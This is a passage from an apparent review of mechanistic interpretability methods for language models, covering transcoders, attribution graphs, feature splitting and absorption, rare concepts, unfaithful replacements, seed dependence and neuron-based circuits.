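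Another approach is to replace the attention layers as well as the MLP layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) breaks attention into many small units, few of which are active at once. Combining these units with transcoders in a two-layer transformer gave a clear graph of induction, the kind of copying behind Haiku's "Aunt Sally" completion. The model was too small to do much else of interest. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, which presents work by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, now provides graphs of this kind for the larger Qwen3-1.7B. Each attention unit comes with a list of the feature pairs that made it attend from one position to another. But each extra replacement can add errors. Kamath and colleagues had tried two other ways of representing attention with features, and abandoned them because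 error nodes came to dominate the graphs.

### Splitting and absorption

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say 'during'" feature was active on only some of the prompts, and the features became more specific as the dictionary grew. Researchers call this feature splitting.

Splitting makes failed interventions hard to interpret. If a researcher switches on one of these features and nothing happens, the model may still use "during" as she supposed, with most of the effect spread over features she left alone. Ablation has the same problem. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that removing a single cross-layer transcoder feature usually has no effect because the features are so redundant. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect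 when removed alone.

The usual remedy is to group similar features and intervene on the whole group, as Birardi and Paulo did with state capitals. But researchers have to judge which features belong together, and different members of a group may be active on different prompts.

Absorption is harder to notice. A specific feature activates in place of a general one, so the general feature can end up representing something like "U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles". An invented example shows why this might happen. Suppose the network's direction for "U.S. city" is (1, 0) and its direction for whatever is special about New York is (0, 1), so a mention of New York gives the activation (1, 1).

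| Features in the dictionary | Coefficients on New York | Active features |
|---|---|---|
| City (1, 0) and New York (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| City (1, 0) and New York (1, 1) | 0 and 1 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, but training rewards using fewer features, so it favours the dictionary in the lower row. The "U.S. city" feature is then inactive on New York, although the network represents New York as a city. Switching the feature on at a strength of 1 changes the activation to (2, 1), which doubles the city part. A researcher may think she has added a missing concept when she has only amplified one that was already there. She can avoid this mistake by checking how far the activation already extends along a general feature's direction before switching that feature on. Here it extends by 1, even though the feature's coefficient is 0.

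### Rare concepts

Templeton and colleagues' estimate that a concept found once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary of about a billion features follows from a simple argument. Suppose that a concept appears on a share p of tokens, and that giving it its own feature reduces the reconstruction error by Δ each time. The average saving is pΔ. With room for N features, training will tend to favour the concepts with the largest savings. If Δ is similar for all concepts, these are simply the N most common ones. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the r-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/r. If concepts do too, and the r-th appears on about one token in r, then a concept of frequency p gets a feature only when

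N ≥ 1/p

Real training is messier than this, but the argument explains why each doubling of the dictionary only reaches concepts about half as common.

A large enough dictionary also needs enough training examples of a concept to learn a feature for it. Ameisen and colleagues trained their largest Haiku transcoder on about 16 billion tokens, in which a concept that occurs once every billion tokens would appear about 16 times.

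*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a failure of this kind in a dictionary for bird photographs. Very few of the birds had purple underparts, and the SAE learned no feature for them. None of the four images retrieved for purple underparts showed a bird that had them. A procedure that always picks the best available match can therefore give a rare concept's name to a feature for something else.

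Adding features to the dictionary didn't reliably improve the match between features and annotated concepts. The match generally improved up to 2,048 features with TopK, but peaked at 512 and then declined with a variant called BatchTopK. Each score is the trained dictionary's result minus an untrained dictionary's, because a larger dictionary produces more matches by chance.

Even when a rare concept gets a feature, its label rests on few examples. If four randomly chosen examples all show a bird's purple belly, the feature could still respond to something else more than half the time, at the upper 95% confidence limit. With 16 such examples, that limit falls to about 17%. In practice the uncertainty is greater, since researchers usually look at the strongest activations instead of a random sample.

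Labels can be wrong even for common features. Ameisen and colleagues checked features for two-digit addition against all 10,000 possible sums and found numerous mistakes in the labels they had made from text alone. They had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it responded only to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Someone who switched it on to test what the model does after computing a sum would have intervened one step too early. Nobody can run such a check for a rare concept in ordinary language, because nobody can list all the inputs.

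A specialised dictionary, trained only on text from one field, should help with both problems. If a chemical term appears once in a billion tokens of general text but once in 100,000 tokens of chemistry, then by the rule above the dictionary needs about 100,000 features instead of a billion, and the same amount of training text contains 10,000 times as many examples of the term. However, such a dictionary will probably describe other text poorly, so if a prompt mixes chemistry with a request for secrecy, the errors on the request may be large. A specialised dictionary can also still miss concepts that are rare within its field, as the one trained only on birds missed purple underparts.

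An SAE may miss a concept because it is rare. The J-lens largely avoids this problem, because every token in the vocabulary gets a direction however rarely it appears. But it may miss a concept that no single word expresses. It has a direction for "purple" but none for "purple underparts", and a list of single tokens can't show whether the belly or the wings are purple. The template lens adds common longer words but not phrases.

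### Matching the output by other means

A transcoder may reproduce a layer's output through a different mechanism from the one the network uses. Researchers call a transcoder mechanistically faithful if the two mechanisms match.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note, gives a simple case of failure. The network takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each, using two ReLU neurons per number:

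|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random inputs finds these same units. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder now also learned a feature that recognises this input and outputs the memorised answer:

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The network has nothing of the kind. The transcoder benefits because it can handle p with one active feature instead of three.

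A small change to the input shows the difference. Let λ = 1 and b = 2, with only the memorised feature active. On p, the feature correctly outputs 3 − 2 = 1 in each of the first three places. If the first number in p rises to 1.1, the network outputs (1.1, 1, 1), but the transcoder outputs (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). A map based on this transcoder would show the first number affecting all three outputs, even though it affects only one in the network.

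In the toy case, Olah removed the memorised feature by also penalising differences between the transcoder's derivatives and the network's. However, Olah doubts that an exact match is desirable in real networks, where superposition blurs the derivatives.

Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out intermediate steps, because an early feature can write directly to late layers and supply the result of a later step without any feature for the steps between. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model with known logic, where the transcoder replaced a multi-step circuit with a sum of single-step ones. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in real graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer.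 The reduced version is easier to read, but it hid the fact that features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other.

This distortion tends to remove steps, so it gives little reason to doubt the Texas step between Dallas and Austin. But the direct link from Dallas to Austin in the same graph may be either a shortcut in the model or a side effect of letting features write across layers.

### How far ahead the graph predicts

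A faithful replacement should respond to a disturbance as the original model does, so faithfulness can be tested. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to their 18-layer model and to its replacement, with the error terms added back and attention frozen in both. They compared how the activations changed in later layers.

One layer later, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers later, but much worse after many layers. The predicted direction became gradually less accurate, while the predicted size could become wildly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen rescaling factors cause the errors in size.

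These results are compatible with the correlation of 0.72 between graph influence and ablation effects, because that figure only measures how well the graph ranks the effects. A graph can rank them correctly and still get their sizes wrong. It is therefore reasonable to use a graph to decide which features to test, but unwise to rely on it to predict how much a late feature will change.

How often the replacement predicts the same next word as the original model is weaker evidence and depends heavily on the prompts. Ameisen and colleagues' figure of 50% comes from prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on its own task prompts, and concludes that poor transcoders can't explain why it found no circuit for one of the tasks. That conclusion is too strong, because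 a poor transcoder can still give the right output, as Olah's does on p.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that two mechanisms with the same outputs look equally faithful on such a test. It also notes that researchers who manipulate a transcoder's features measure the effect in the original model. This is a safeguard because, although a badly chosen feature may lead researchers to mislabel an experiment, the change in the answer still comes from the network itself.

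### The same training with a different seed

The features in a dictionary depend partly on the seed, the number that determines the random weights training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that just 30% of the features were shared. This suggests that dictionaries do not simply uncover the network's own features. TopK dictionaries varied more across seeds than ReLU ones.

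The disagreement is mostly about less important features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another training run. The features that did reappear carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. The others had little effect individually, and most of them responded to rare surface details of the text. Together, however, they spanned similar subspaces in each run, so they were not simply noise. This is possible because two dictionaries can cover the same plane with different pairs of directions.

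Li measured what this does to attribution graphs, using SAEs for Pythia-70M trained from six seeds. The score below is the share of one seed's graph that another seed's dictionary can reproduce:

| How Li translated the graph | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole graph, each feature matched to at most one other | 0.22 |
| Whole graph, each feature rebuilt from a few others | 0.57 |
| Links between active features, rebuilt from all the other seed's features | 0.85 |
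| Links between active features, rebuilt only from the other seed's active features | 0.47 |

The most important result here is the drop from 0.85 to 0.47, which means that inactive features in one dictionary take on part of the role of active features in the other. Most of these were only just inactive, since restoring the 10% closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random 10% recovered 11%. A feature just below the cutoff in one dictionary may therefore be active in another, so its absence from a graph is weak evidence about the network. Repeating the analysis with a second seed, or at least looking just below the cutoff, would make such an absence safer to interpret.

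### Using the network's own neurons

Researchers can also use neurons instead of a learned dictionary. Most have avoided neurons because many are polysemantic, and because earlier circuits made of neurons were much larger than those made of SAE features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neuron circuits were large mostly because of how researchers had searched for them.

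They tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Let m be the model's preference for the right verb form. They measured how much of it a circuit C preserves as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the intact model, C keeps only the circuit's units and sets all the others to their average values, and ∅ sets every unit to its average. A perfect circuit scores 1, and removing it from the model should bring the score to 0.

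Earlier work had measured the MLP layer's output, after its final matrix has mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAEs, and about 200 neurons came close to the ideal score on both tests.

Neurons need no training, leave no reconstruction error in the MLP layers, and don't vary with a random seed, but they are still hard to name. To address this, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons that depend on the same words in the prompt and promote the same outputs, then has a language model describe each group. On the state-capital task, these descriptions predicted what the groups responded to about as well as human-written descriptions did (correlation of 0.77 versus 0.78), and predicted the groups' effect on the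 output better (0.81 versus 0.65).

Using neurons also leaves no natural list of inactive features to choose from, because almost no neuron is ever completely off. Llama's neurons use a smooth function, x · σ(x), which is exactly zero only when x is zero. Arora and colleagues' method freezes attention, so switching to neurons doesn't help explain why a head attended where it did.

### What survives a change of basis

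GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier research traced this to neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* repeated the analysis with a cross-layer transcoder and found the same broad mechanism, with features that promote larger numbers, but the individual features had different roles from the neurons. Some of the most influential features promoted late years almost regardless of the starting year, while one contributed only when the starting year ended in 11. Others promoted even numbers or multiples of five. Goodfire chose the features using a single prompt, which may explain some of these irregularities.

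Addition shows a similar split. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for 36 + 59, one set of paths estimates the rough size of the sum and another works out its last digit. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed only the last digit of the answer, from 95 to 98. Other researchers, who started from the geometry of the activations, found numbers arranged along a helix, with addition working like the rotation of a clock hand. Both accounts separate size from final digits, but they differ on how the digits combine, because the transcoder's features look like entries in a lookup table. The joint review suggests that transcoders "shatter" geometric structures because their training preserves information but not shape. Many separate features can approximate a smooth curve, so finding features that look like table entries is poor evidence that the network uses a table.

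The two-step route from a city to its state and then to the state's capital has held up best. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues found it with transcoder features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Arora and colleagues found a very similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, where small groups of neurons map a city to its state and steering them changes the answer. The two studies used different models as well as different bases, so they don't isolate the effect of the dictionary, but an intermediate step found by two such different methods is unlikely to be an artifact of both. Both analyses hold attention fixed when they draw the graph, so their agreement can't confirm how information moves between words. The J-lens swaps on Claude's two-hop questions help here, since they led to the predicted answers without a trained dictionary.
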